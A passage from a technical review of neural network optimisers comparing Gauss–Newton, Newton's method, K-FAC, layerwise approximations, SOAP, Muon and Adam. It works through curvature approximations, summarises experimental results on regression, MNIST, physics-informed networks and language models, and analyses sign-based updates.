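The model's curvature stayed influential for longer on the path taken by Newton's method than on the path of the Jacobian-only variant. In one seed, the similarity between the GGN and Newton directions was only 0.24 at a loss near 10⁻² and 0.65 near 10⁻⁵ on Newton's path, compared with 0.79 and 0.97 on the variant's path. Best McKay and colleagues infer that Newton's method favours regions where the second term remains large.

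Rhee and Byun (2026) prove in *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians* that, for least-squares problems with a small penalty on the weights, such regions can exist even where the loss is very low. They define the relative error as the largest difference between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix in any direction, as a fraction of the Gauss–Newton curvature in that direction. Under their smoothness conditions, this error is below about 0.30 at every global minimum, but the set of low-loss weights that includes these minima also contains a point where the error is at least 1.875 and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

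The cause is the null space of J. The GGN is zero there and only the penalty supplies curvature, so even a tiny residual can make the term containing the model's second derivatives dominate. In the product network with equal weights, a residual of 0.01 gives a curvature of −0.01 along (1, −1), where the GGN gives none. The theorem does not show that Newton's method reaches such points.

The table below gives the final results of the regression runs and of a later test on handwritten digits. The regression columns show the mean squared error on a finer grid of points.

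| Optimiser | Quartic loss | Log-cosh loss | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGN | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 84.9% |
| Jacobian-only | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 98.1% |
| Newton | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.4% |
| Muon | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.4% |
| Adam | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.7% |

With the quartic loss, the GGN's error was about 17,000 times smaller than that of Muon, the next best. The Jacobian-only variant also whitens the error but did no better than Newton's method, and its residual equation largely explains why. No step was longer than 1, so τ was at most about 7,000. Under the equation, any residual that began near 1 is still about 0.0085 at τ = 7,000. The square of that residual is 7 × 10⁻⁵, about half the measured error. Under the GGN's equation, the error falls to the much lower value in the table by τ = 30.

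The log-cosh loss is close to the squared loss when residuals are small, and there the two variants behaved almost identically and beat the others by a factor of at least 20,000. The results on the two losses support the theory well, because it predicted when the variants would agree and when they would differ.

Neither Adam nor Muon followed the ideal direction for most of training. Adam's alignment with the residual was low on the quartic loss and a little higher on log-cosh. Muon's alignment became fairly high on the quartic loss, but only near convergence.

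### Digits, a differential equation and value functions

The MNIST test used cross-entropy loss and a network with 118,282 parameters. The GGN, the Jacobian-only variant and Newton's method ran for three epochs in batches of 512, and Adam and Muon ran for fifteen epochs. For this loss, the residual equations predict faster learning with the GGN than with the Jacobian-only variant, but the GGN finished last. Its accuracy reached about 90 per cent within roughly ten steps and then fell. The Jacobian-only variant finished first, although its equation predicts that learning will slow.

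At two points on a Muon run, with accuracies of 75 and 85 per cent, the GGN's output change had similarities of 0.91 and 0.93 with its own ideal, H⁺r, so the direction of its update was not the main fault. Best McKay and colleagues attribute the collapse to H, whose eigenvalues approach zero as the network becomes confident, making its inversion numerically unstable. They ran this test in single precision, and their settings include a cut-off for small eigenvalues but no damping, so a damped GGN might have done better. Newton's method beat the GGN here, and they suggest that the model's own curvature may have compensated for the near-zero eigenvalues.

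The third test was a physics-informed neural network, whose loss measures how far the network's output is from satisfying a differential equation. Best McKay and colleagues chose the Allen–Cahn equation and a network with 3,021 parameters. The residual has about 960 entries, one for each point where they check the equation, the initial condition or the boundary condition. The loss is a squared error, so the GGN and the Jacobian-only variant are the same.

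Over five seeds, Gauss–Newton reached a relative error of 0.01 per cent in about 4,000 steps. Adam ended at 40 per cent and Newton's method at 99 per cent, even with twice as many steps as Gauss–Newton. The zero function has an error of 100 per cent. It satisfies the equation and the boundary condition but not the initial condition, so Newton's method may have stalled near it.

Müller and Zeinhofer had also trained physics-informed networks, on a two-dimensional Poisson equation. Newton's method did much better than Adam and gradient descent, but a function-space method equivalent to Gauss–Newton on that problem was the most accurate by several orders of magnitude.

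The last test was the double-integrator problem from reinforcement learning, in which a controller pushes a mass with a force of +1 or −1 and must bring it to rest at the origin as quickly as possible. The value function gives the shortest time needed from each position and velocity. The network learns this function from 4,000 sampled states, but its training targets depend on its own current predictions, so they change after every step. Practitioners usually add several techniques to stabilise training, but Best McKay and colleagues used none.

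Only Gauss–Newton recovered the S-shaped pattern of the exact solution. Newton's method found a coarse version, and Adam and Muon missed the basic structure. The comparison is hard to interpret because the listed settings give Gauss–Newton and Newton's method 2,000 steps and Adam and Muon 200, although a note beside them describes the step counts as equal. Best McKay and colleagues expected longer runs to make Adam and Muon less stable.

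A companion experiment on pendulum swing-up used SOAP, a variant of Shampoo that can be viewed as a layer-by-layer approximation to Gauss–Newton. Training with SOAP produced a successful controller from 50,000 random transitions, whereas AdamW (Adam with a different form of weight decay) needed 500,000 before its median success rate passed 50 per cent.

### Whitening or saddle points

The residual equations assume that the rows of J are linearly independent. They could be in these tests because every batch had more parameters than outputs. With fewer parameters than outputs, whitening applies only within the tangent space. *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) proves that in this case Gauss–Newton follows the loss gradient projected onto that space, in the limit of short steps.

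Best McKay and colleagues also avoided inverting the full matrices by using sketching, a randomised method that estimates the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. For MNIST, the listed rank is 350, while a batch has 5,120 outputs, so a step of this rank can whiten the error in at most 350 directions. The method can adjust the rank during training. The snapshots of update directions used much larger sketches, of about 5,000 directions for MNIST, so they show the ideal step more faithfully than the training runs do.

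The sketched methods also chose the length of each step from 31 candidates, while Adam and Muon followed a fixed schedule. Newton's method and Gauss–Newton used the same line search, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The networks were small, and Best McKay and colleagues say their approach does not scale to the largest networks.

The treatment of negative curvature matters more for the explanation. *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (Rowan, 2025) attributes the failures of Newton's method to saddle points. Rowan trained a network with 140 parameters to fit 2 sin(4πx), using the exact Hessian with light damping. In nine of ten runs, the network converged to zero output everywhere. In the run Rowan examined, the Hessian at that solution had both positive and negative eigenvalues. Adam fitted the same function without difficulty. On a physics-informed problem, all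 five Newton runs ended at zero.

In Rowan's account, Gauss–Newton would succeed because its matrix has no negative eigenvalues, whether or not it whitens the error. Best McKay and colleagues partly control for this by setting the Hessian's negative eigenvalues to zero in their sketch. This stops Newton's method from climbing towards a saddle point, but it also stops any movement along those eigenvectors. In the product network with both weights at 0.1, the gradient lies entirely along a direction of negative curvature, so the clipped Newton step is zero.

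Saddle-free Newton instead replaces each Hessian eigenvalue with its absolute value. In the same example, it raises each weight by 0.101, away from the saddle point. *SASSHA* (2025) compared training with and without absolute values in an optimiser that uses only the diagonal of the Hessian. Without them, a 32-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR images ended at a saddle point with a higher training loss.

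Some evidence also suggests that saddle-free Newton, a modified Newton's method, can outperform Gauss–Newton. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) trained a network with seven hidden layers to compress and reconstruct MNIST digits. Gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0, and saddle-free Newton then reduced it to 0.57. The previous best, 0.69, came from the Hessian-free method, which uses the GGN despite its name. The training procedures differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curvature matrix. A more scalable version, in *Series of Hessian-Vector Products for Tractable Saddle-Free Newton Optimisation of Neural Networks* (2023), performed about as well as Adam and K-FAC but not consistently better.

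Best McKay and colleagues did not test saddle-free Newton. Their regression results are still hard to explain by saddle points alone, because the GGN's residual followed the predicted curve and the choice of loss changed the Jacobian-only variant's performance as predicted. However, clipping may contribute as much as whitening to the size of the gap between Gauss–Newton and Newton.

Whitening also explains less about Adam and Muon. Best McKay and colleagues state that the direction of a single step does not fully explain the behaviour of methods with momentum, which reduce the residual even when their individual updates point in other directions. On the quartic loss, Muon's update had a similarity of only 0.15 with the ideal correction at the first snapshot, yet Muon ended with a fifth of the error of Newton's method. Adam reached 97.7 per cent on MNIST despite low alignment throughout. Many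 poorly aligned steps can together reach the targets, but the one-step equations do not describe how.

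## Layer-by-layer approximations and what they lose

The matrix that natural gradient and Gauss–Newton invert is too large to store for a big model. For a model with 150 million parameters, it has 150 million squared, or 2.25 × 10¹⁶, entries. At four bytes each, they would take up 90 petabytes, about the combined memory of a million 80-gigabyte graphics processors. Symmetry halves the storage, but a standard inversion would still take on the order of 10²⁴ operations, and the matrix changes after every step.

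Practical methods therefore keep only part of the matrix. The most common choice is the block-diagonal approximation, which keeps the entries that pair two parameters in the same layer and sets all the others to zero. The inverse of such a matrix consists of the inverses of its blocks, so an optimiser can compute each layer's step separately.

### What separate steps do to the outputs

Let J_l be the columns of J that belong to layer l. For the squared loss, the layer's block is J_lᵀJ_l, and its step is −η (J_lᵀJ_l)⁺ J_lᵀ r. Multiplying by J_l gives the output change −η P_l r, where P_l is the projection onto the output changes that layer l can produce on its own. For a network with m layers, the total is

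Δf ≈ −η (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_m) r

If every layer can produce any output change by itself, each P_l is the identity and Δf ≈ −η m r. Each layer's update makes the whole correction without accounting for the other layers' updates, so the network overshoots by a factor of m. Dividing the learning rate by m fixes this.

The product network aw has two layers of one weight each. At (1, 1) with a target of 2, all four entries of the Fisher matrix are 1. The block-diagonal approximation drops the off-diagonal entries, and its full step raises each weight by 1, which takes the output from 1 to 4. With half the learning rate, each weight rises by 0.5 and the output reaches 2.25, the same as with the natural gradient. From (2, ½), however, the natural gradient takes the output to 2.06, while the halved block-diagonal step moves the weights to (3, 0.75) and the output again reaches 2.25.

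The requirement on the layers is much stricter than for exact natural gradient, where only the network as a whole must be able to reach every output change. If the layers' reachable changes differ, the eigenvalues of the sum of projections can lie anywhere between 0 and m, and some parts of the error shrink faster than others.

### K-FAC

In big models, even a single block is too large to work with directly. The 150-million-parameter language model that Abreu and colleagues trained has feed-forward weight matrices of 768 by 3,072 entries, so the block for one of them has 5.6 trillion entries, or 22 terabytes. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, replaces each block with two much smaller matrices.

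For a single example, a weight matrix W multiplies an input vector h. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to compute δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to Wh. The gradient with respect to W is then the matrix δhᵀ. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that this formula is exact and follows from the chain rule.

An entry of the Fisher block pairs the weight from input j to output i with the weight from input j′ to output i′. It is the average of δ_i δ_i′ h_j h_j′ over the examples, with the labels drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC replaces the average of this product with a product of two averages:

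A = average of h hᵀ,  B = average of δ δᵀ,  block ≈ A ⊗ B

The Kronecker product A ⊗ B is the large matrix containing the product of each entry of A with each entry of B. In the example above, A and B together have 10 million entries and take 40 megabytes. *Hamilton-Zero* (2026), which uses K-FAC to train a network for quantum physics, notes that the replacement is exact when h and δ are independent.

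Suppose h and δ are single numbers, with (h, δ) equal to (3, 1) on one example and (1, 3) on another. The true average of h²δ² is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the average of h² by the average of δ² and gets 5 × 5 = 25, so its step is 2.8 times too short. If the pairs are (3, 3) and (1, 1), the true average is 41 and the estimate is still 25, so the step is too long.

The inverse of A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, which turns the update for the weight matrix into two ordinary matrix multiplications:

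ΔW = −η B⁻¹ (∇_W L) A⁻¹

Here ∇_W L is the gradient arranged in the shape of W. The factor A⁻¹ compensates for correlated inputs to the layer, and B⁻¹ for correlated backpropagated signals. In the linear two-parameter example, A is JᵀJ/2 and B is 1, so K-FAC gives the exact natural gradient.

Implementations usually add damping to each factor and average the factors over recent steps. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, uses (B + √γ I)⁻¹ (∇_W L) (A + √γ I)⁻¹ for a small number γ. It also computes δ from the actual training loss, which saves a backward pass but makes the factors approximate the empirical Fisher. Researchers have extended K-FAC from fully connected layers to convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks (*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*,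 2026).

### The isotropic condition

Karakida and Osawa asked when such approximations train as fast as the exact method. Let G be the approximate Fisher matrix, averaged over the n training examples. Written out, the isotropic condition from the discussion of preconditioned kernels is

J G⁻¹ Jᵀ / n = α I

As long as J stays constant, each step then multiplies every part of the residual by 1 − αη, regardless of the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel. Karakida and Osawa proved that the block-diagonal approximation satisfies the condition with α equal to the number of layers, m, the same factor that came from the sum of projections. With a learning rate of c/m, it reduces the training error exactly as the natural gradient does with a learning rate of c.

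The proof covers fully connected networks in the infinite-width limit with the squared loss. The inputs must be distinct and have length 1, and the activation function and its derivative must be smooth enough. The large width keeps J almost constant and gives every layer enough weights to fit all the outputs alone. In an experiment with 100 MNIST images of 0s and 7s and a three-layer ReLU network of width 4,096, the measured training curves matched the formula. The block-diagonal method beat gradient descent at gradient descent's recommended learning rate, even when the block-diagonal method's own learning rate was not optimal.

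Keeping more of the matrix does not necessarily make the approximation better. The block tri-diagonal version also keeps the entries that pair neighbouring layers, and its behaviour depends strangely on depth. Let Σ be an m × m matrix with a 1 for every pair of layers the approximation keeps and a 0 elsewhere. Karakida and Osawa show that layer l contributes w_l times the full correction, where the weights w solve Σw = (1, …, 1), and that α is the sum of the weights.

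For the block-diagonal version, every weight is 1. For the tri-diagonal version with three layers, the weights are (0, 1, 0), so in this limit only the middle layer moves. With four layers they are (1, 0, 0, 1). With five layers, (1 − t, t, 0, 1 − t, t) is a solution for every t, so Σ has no inverse. It also has no inverse at 8 layers, 11 layers and every third depth after that. In the experiments, the four-layer network approached the predicted curve as the damping shrank, whereas training of the five-layer network diverged.

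Karakida and Osawa describe Σ as positive definite at the other depths, but their eigenvalue formula gives it a negative eigenvalue whenever there are three or more layers (−0.41 for three). The calculation of the weights still works because it needs only an inverse, but the tri-diagonal matrix is no longer a valid measure of how much the predictions change.

Karakida and Osawa proved that smaller blocks, one per hidden unit, also satisfy the condition under an additional assumption about the backpropagated signals. Keeping only the diagonal entries does not satisfy it. In their test of this diagonal version with a three-layer ReLU network and 80 random inputs, the condition number was lower than the NTK's but stayed above 1 however wide the network was.

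In the two-parameter example, JᵀJ has 2.02 in both diagonal entries and 1.98 in both off-diagonal ones. A diagonal approximation discards the off-diagonal entries, which hold all the information about the two inputs being nearly alike. The remaining diagonal matrix is a multiple of the identity, so dividing by it gives plain gradient descent with a different learning rate, and the condition number stays at 100.

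### When K-FAC keeps the errors separate

K-FAC makes a second approximation inside each block, yet Karakida and Osawa found that it can satisfy the isotropic condition too. For a network with one output, the contribution of a layer to the entry of J G⁻¹ Jᵀ for examples s and t is a product of two numbers:

(δ_sᵀ B⁻¹ δ_t) × (h_sᵀ A⁻¹ h_t)

If the vectors h are linearly independent across the examples, the second number is n when s = t and 0 otherwise. The same is true of the first number if the vectors δ are linearly independent. Either condition alone stops a step taken for one example from changing the output on another. When both hold, the errors shrink at equal rates and α = nm. The extra factor n appears because K-FAC averages over the examples twice, once in A and once in B. With 100 examples and three layers, the best learning rate is then 1/300.

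In the first layer, h is the raw input, so linear independence requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the result applies to at most 784 images. With more examples than input dimensions, the first layer's contribution to example s is its leverage, the s-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X has one input per row. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is high for inputs unlike the rest. For example, two nearly identical inputs and a third perpendicular to both have leverages of about ½, ½ and 1.

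If all m layers train, the other layers contribute m − 1 to every example, so the fastest error shrinks at most m/(m − 1) times as fast as the slowest, or 1.5 times for three layers. The effect is much larger in the two-layer ReLU network that Zhang, Martens and Grosse analysed, where only the first layer trains and leverage sets the whole rate. Their theorem for K-FAC guarantees, with high probability over the starting weights,

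‖r_k‖² ≤ (1 − η/λ_max(XᵀX))ᵏ ‖r₀‖²

for learning rates up to the order of λ_min(XᵀX). The guaranteed speed therefore depends on the condition number of XᵀX, whereas for gradient descent it depends on that of the kernel. If the condition number is 100 and η equals λ_min, the bound promises a 1 per cent reduction in squared error per step. The theorem keeps the assumptions of the one for exact natural gradient, adds that the inputs must span the input space, and needs a somewhat wider network.

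A suitable linear transformation of the inputs, followed by rescaling each input to length 1, makes the condition number 1 and all the leverages equal. K-FAC then matches the exact method. Karakida and Osawa found that the same preprocessing works in deep networks. They left open the case of networks with several outputs.

Language models are far from meeting these conditions. A layer of width 768 can have at most 768 linearly independent input vectors, while a training batch may contain millions of tokens. The theorems show that layerwise methods can lose only a factor in the learning rate, but experiments are needed to measure how much they lose in practice.

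### How large the discarded terms are

In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) measured the effect of the Hessian terms that pair different layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector and took the part of the result belonging to one layer, then did the same with the vector set to zero outside that layer. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two results would be equal. For Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers, they differed by a relative error of 0.94, with a cosine similarity of 0.31.

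For a random vector, the square of that similarity is roughly the fraction of a layer's curvature, measured by squared entries, that lies in the layer's own diagonal block. Here that fraction is about 1/10, compared with 1/28 if the curvature were spread equally over the 28 layers. The diagonal blocks therefore hold more curvature than the average off-diagonal block, but only a small part of the total.

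On a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write code, the relative error was 1.21 and the similarity was 0.004. Noise probably explains part of this. The other layers' contributions should, on average, be perpendicular to the layer's own, so the similarity should equal the ratio of the two results' lengths. The reported error implies a ratio of about 0.7, far above the measured similarity.

Block-diagonal approximations can fail catastrophically when accurate curvature values are needed, as Granziol and Juarev conclude, but their results don't show that these approximations slow training. They measured the Hessian rather than the GGN, and they tested random vectors, which are not directions in which an optimiser would move. Most importantly, an approximation can discard large terms and still give a good step. In the product network at (1, 1), the off-diagonal entries are as large as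 the diagonal ones, yet dropping them does no harm once the learning rate is halved.

### Full Gauss–Newton on a language model

To test the effect on training speed directly, Abreu and colleagues trained their 45- and 150-million-parameter transformers on C4, a large collection of web text, using full Gauss–Newton steps, layerwise Gauss–Newton steps or existing optimisers.

The Gauss–Newton step is the lowest point of a quadratic approximation to the loss, which treats the network as linear in its weights. Their method searches for that point without forming the GGN. The gradient of the approximation with respect to Δθ is

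Jᵀ (∇_f L + H J Δθ)

The program first computes J Δθ with a Jacobian-vector product, which works forward through the network and avoids building J. It then multiplies by H, which acts on each token's scores separately, adds the loss slopes and backpropagates the result. Each evaluation needs one more forward pass than a normal gradient. Muon, the inner optimiser, uses these gradients to search for the best Δθ.

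The layerwise version linearises the network in one layer's weights at a time, holding the others fixed, and merges the solutions before the line search. It is a block-diagonal Gauss–Newton method with no Kronecker approximation. It needed smaller steps to stay stable, down to 0.04 of the full step, compared with 0.25 for the full method. This fits the theory, under which the step should be about 12 times smaller for a 12-layer model.

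Abreu and colleagues counted the steps each method needed to train the 150-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.25. The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

| Method | Tokens per step | Steps to loss 3.25 | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss–Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
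| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

SOAP took 5.4 times as many steps as full Gauss–Newton, and Muon took 16 times as many. Ignoring the interactions between layers increased Gauss–Newton's step count by a factor of only 1.4, although the layerwise run used half the batch size. The remaining gap, between 78 steps for layerwise Gauss–Newton and 292 for SOAP, must come from SOAP's approximations within each layer and from how it estimates its matrices from past gradients. For this model, the approximations within layers appear to lose much more than ignoring the interactions between them. Abreu and colleagues didn't test K-FAC, so it is unknown how much its approximations lose.

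A further variant kept the exact cross-entropy loss on the linearised network and did about as well as Gauss–Newton, so the quadratic approximation of the loss does not limit the method's performance. Unlike Gauss–Newton, the variant also worked without a line search, plausibly because the quadratic approximation can lead to enormous changes in the raw scores, as in the two-class example in the previous section, and the exact loss does not.

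### Critical batch size

The advantage depends heavily on the batch size. Doubling the batch halves the variance of the gradient, and as long as noise is what limits training, it also nearly halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the slow directions of the loss become the limit, and larger batches stop reducing the number of steps. A better preconditioner speeds up the slow directions, so it should raise the critical batch size.

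Abreu and colleagues measured how many steps each optimiser needed to reach a loss of 3.4 at different batch sizes. AdamW's step count levelled off at about 4 million tokens per batch. SOAP and Muon improved up to 12 million but gained little between 12 and 40 million. Gauss–Newton was still improving at 40 million, the largest batch size in that test.

They also trained each model on a fixed total of 3 billion tokens. SOAP and Gauss–Newton reached similar losses with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, the budget allowed only about 20 steps, and Gauss–Newton still reached a loss of 3.45. AdamW reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens but ended above 4.4 with batches of 120 million. Layerwise Gauss–Newton performed comparably to the full version with batches of up to 40 million tokens.

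### Fewer steps, more computation

Step counts make Gauss–Newton look faster than it is because each step contains a long inner computation. In the 150-million-parameter runs, Muon processed 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, so one Gauss–Newton step on 240 million tokens contains about 1,800 inner Muon steps, and 54 Gauss–Newton steps contain almost 100,000, all run one after another. The result therefore shows how much a good curvature matrix could achieve per update, but the method as it stands does not shorten training.

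Abreu and colleagues say their implementation is roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training. The run times they list for the fixed-budget experiments suggest a larger gap. The existing optimisers took 6 to 20 hours on one GPU, while Gauss–Newton took one to three days on four, or about 15 times as many GPU-hours. The layerwise runs took three to seven days on four GPUs.

Every run also started from a model that AdamW had already trained on 5 per cent of the standard token budget, so the comparison leaves out the earliest phase of training, when the weights are still close to random. Carrying information over from one step's inner problem to the next helped, which suggests that Muon had not fully solved each problem. The true Gauss–Newton step might do better than the reported results, or worse if the incomplete solution acts as a form of damping.

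### Cheaper versions

Researchers in 2026 have tried to get more of this benefit with less computation. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (Korbit and Zanon, 2026) simplifies the loss curvature H and makes no layer-by-layer approximation. It splits each example's H into two parts, one comparing the correct label with all the others combined and the other comparing the wrong labels with one another. The method drops the second part, so each example contributes one row to the system instead of one per class. With 512 examples and 100 classes, the system has 512 rows instead of 51,200.

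The approximation loses nothing with two classes, and little when one wrong label dominates. If the correct label has probability 0.6 and four wrong ones have 0.1 each, the dropped part accounts for half the trace of H. On CIFAR-100 with a 20-layer convolutional network, the method reached a test accuracy similar to that of the full GGN, and its updates were faster.

Dufort-Labbé, Bacon and colleagues (2026) account for interactions between layers in *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks*. They write the exact step as a control problem in which a change to one layer's weights alters the signal passed to the next, and the objective depends on the final outputs. The exact solution takes too much computation for large networks, so they learn a separate preconditioner for each layer by minimising this shared objective. Each preconditioner therefore takes the other layers'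 updates into account. In the product network at (1, 1), minimising the shared objective with equal preconditioners gives the halved step without dividing by the number of layers afterwards.

The experiments included ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and a transformer on German–English translation. The method improved training, and often final test performance too, for a modest increase in running time. It was compared with the ordinary optimisers it wraps, so the results do not show how much of the 1.4-fold gap it recovers.

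The batch-size pattern also appears with optimisers that take far less computation than Gauss–Newton. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) introduces FOAM, a form of SOAP that needs less computation, and trains GPT-2 small on 2.49 billion tokens. As the batch grew from 0.5 million to 1 million to 2 million tokens, AdamW's validation loss rose from 3.370 to 3.465 to 3.956, while FOAM's rose from 3.309 to 3.315 to 3.364. FOAM's loss at the largest batch was therefore lower than AdamW's best. If each doubling of the batch halves the training time, FOAM reaches AdamW's best loss in 8.2 minutes instead of 24.9. The runs at the two larger sizes used one random seed each.

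Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared SOAP, Muon and AdamW at a much larger scale in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, training models with billions of parameters on trillions of tokens at NVIDIA. SOAP was unstable at large batch sizes, with sudden spikes in the loss, until they recomputed its matrix decomposition at every step and changed its preconditioning. With those changes, SOAP consistently outperformed AdamW, as did Muon.

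## Adam and sign-based updates: what per-parameter scaling does to the outputs

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, stores far less about the curvature than K-FAC or SOAP. It keeps two running averages per parameter and nothing about how parameters interact. If g_t is the gradient at step t, the averages are

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t
v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

where the square acts on each entry separately. Both start at zero, so Adam divides m_t by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v_t by 1 − β₂ᵗ to make up for the empty start. With hats for the corrected averages, the update is

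Δθ = −η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m averages over roughly 10 steps and v over roughly 1,000. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. RMSProp, an older method, uses the current gradient in place of m.

### When Adam acts like the sign of the gradient

On the first step m̂ is g and v̂ is g². Each weight therefore moves by −η g/(|g| + ε), which is almost exactly η in size unless the gradient is about as small as ε. Sign descent, also called SignSGD or SignGD, takes every step this way:

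Δθ = −η sign(∇L)

Adam and sign-based updates stay close while the gradient changes little over Adam's averaging windows. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, relied on this for short runs with a small learning rate and found that fine-tuning with either rule gave comparable results.

Adam stops matching sign descent when the gradient changes suddenly. In the two-parameter example with η = 1, both methods lower each weight by 1 on the first step, and the gradient changes from (4.2, 3.8) to (0.2, −0.2). On the second step, sign descent lowers the first weight by 1 and raises the second by 1. Adam at its usual settings lowers both weights, by 0.70 and 0.63, because the first gradient still dominates its running averages.

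Gradient noise also makes Adam differ from sign descent. If a weight's gradient averages 0.1 but fluctuates by about 1 between batches, √v̂ is near 1 and Adam's average step is only about a tenth of η. Larger batches reduce the fluctuation, and Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, found that Adam with large batches behaves much like sign descent with momentum. Adam also benefited more from larger batches than plain stochastic gradient descent did. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) similarly reports that, on language models, plain gradient descent does poorly with large batches and gets closer to Adam's performance as batches shrink. Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent is therefore largest with large batches, where sign descent approximates Adam best.

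### The output change of a sign step

Putting the sign step into the first-order rule gives

Δf ≈ −η J sign(Jᵀ ∇_f L)

The sign function comes between J and Jᵀ, so they don't combine into the matrix JJᵀ, and no ordinary NTK can describe the step. In the earlier case with two training examples, either example alone gives the same sign step as both together.

From r = (3, 1) with η = 1, the first step lowers both outputs by 2, which removes the shared error and leaves r = (1, −1). The gradient is now about twenty times smaller, but the weights still move by 1 each, to (−2, 0), and the residual becomes (0.8, −0.8). Four more steps like this take the weights to (−6, 4) and the residual to zero, for a total of six steps. Gradient descent needed about 230 steps to shrink the residual from (1, −1) to a tenth of that size.

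That result depends heavily on the choice of η. The two gradient entries have opposite signs only if the shared error is less than a tenth of the contrasting error, and η = 1 removes the shared error exactly. With η = 0.9, the first step leaves a shared error of 0.2, which is too large for the signs to differ. Both weights therefore keep moving together, the shared error alternates between 0.2 and −1.6, and the contrasting error never shrinks.

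### Why the parameter axes matter

Rotating the parameters by 45 degrees, to φ₁ = (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and φ₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2, changes neither the functions the model can represent nor the distances between parameter settings. But with η = 1, the first sign step now lowers φ₁ and φ₂ by 1 each and changes the outputs by (−1.56, −1.27), instead of (−2, −2) with the original parameters. Gradient descent at η = 0.25 changes the outputs by (−2.01, −1.99) with either set of parameters, because a rotation R turns J into J Rᵀ, and J Rᵀ R Jᵀ = J Jᵀ.

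The first rotated step leaves a slightly higher loss, 1.08 against 1, but these axes suit sign descent much better. φ₁ affects only the shared error and φ₂ only the contrasting error, so φ₂ moves the full distance η at every step regardless of the shared error. After seven steps the contrasting error has fallen by 99 per cent, although the shared error still swings between 0.59 and −0.83.

The same holds for a fixed diagonal preconditioner. Dividing the two gradient entries by 4 and 0.04 lowers the condition number from 100 to 1 in the rotated axes, but no positive scaling factors can lower it below 100 in the original axes. Per-parameter scaling helps when the weak directions line up with individual parameters.

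Suppose a linear model has one weight per word, and one word appears in 1,000 training examples and another in only one. Full-batch gradient descent corrects the common word's output 1,000 times as fast as the rare word's, while sign descent moves both weights by η at each step.

Experiments with rotated axes show how much Adam's performance on transformers depends on the choice of axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, rotated each gradient, gave it to Adam, and rotated the resulting update back, so the network itself stayed the same. A random rotation of the whole parameter space slowed training by 16 per cent for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96 per cent for a small vision transformer. It barely affected the training of ResNet-50, a convolutional network on which Adam has less of an advantage. After the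 rotation, the averages in v were more alike across parameters, so Adam's scaling was more uniform. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape* (2024) also found that Adam performed significantly worse with rotation on a GPT-2 of about the same size.

However, GPT-2 trained faster than in the standard axes when Maes and colleagues rotated each layer's weights to line up with the singular vectors of its gradient matrix, updating the rotation every 200 steps. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm, which suggests that Adam gains little from giving those weights separate scales.

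Adam can also cause two networks that start out as the same function to diverge. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a joint rotation of their query and key weights, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Under gradient descent, or a version of Adam with one scale shared by all parameters, the copies remained equivalent up to rounding error. Under ordinary Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 per cent. Singh also proved that no rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry can preserve equivalence under these rotations. Adam does preserve it when the axes are only reordered or their signs flipped. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that rotating the inputs of a feedforward network amounts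 to rotating parameters, so the data's axes matter as well.

### Errors that no per-parameter scaling can balance

The theory of layerwise methods showed that diagonal versions of the Fisher matrix do not make all errors shrink at the same rate, even in very wide networks. Park, Kim and Hong (2026), in *Coupling-robust accuracy in multiphysics physics-informed neural networks via Kronecker-preconditioned optimization*, prove a sharper limitation for networks that solve several linked differential equations. For a heated bar, for example, one network might represent temperature and another displacement. Temperature enters the displacement equation multiplied by a coupling strength γ, so the temperature network's weights affect the residuals of both equations.

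A model with three weights is enough to show the problem. Let the first two weights belong to the temperature network and the third to the displacement network, with

J = [[1, 0, 0], [γ, γ, 1]]

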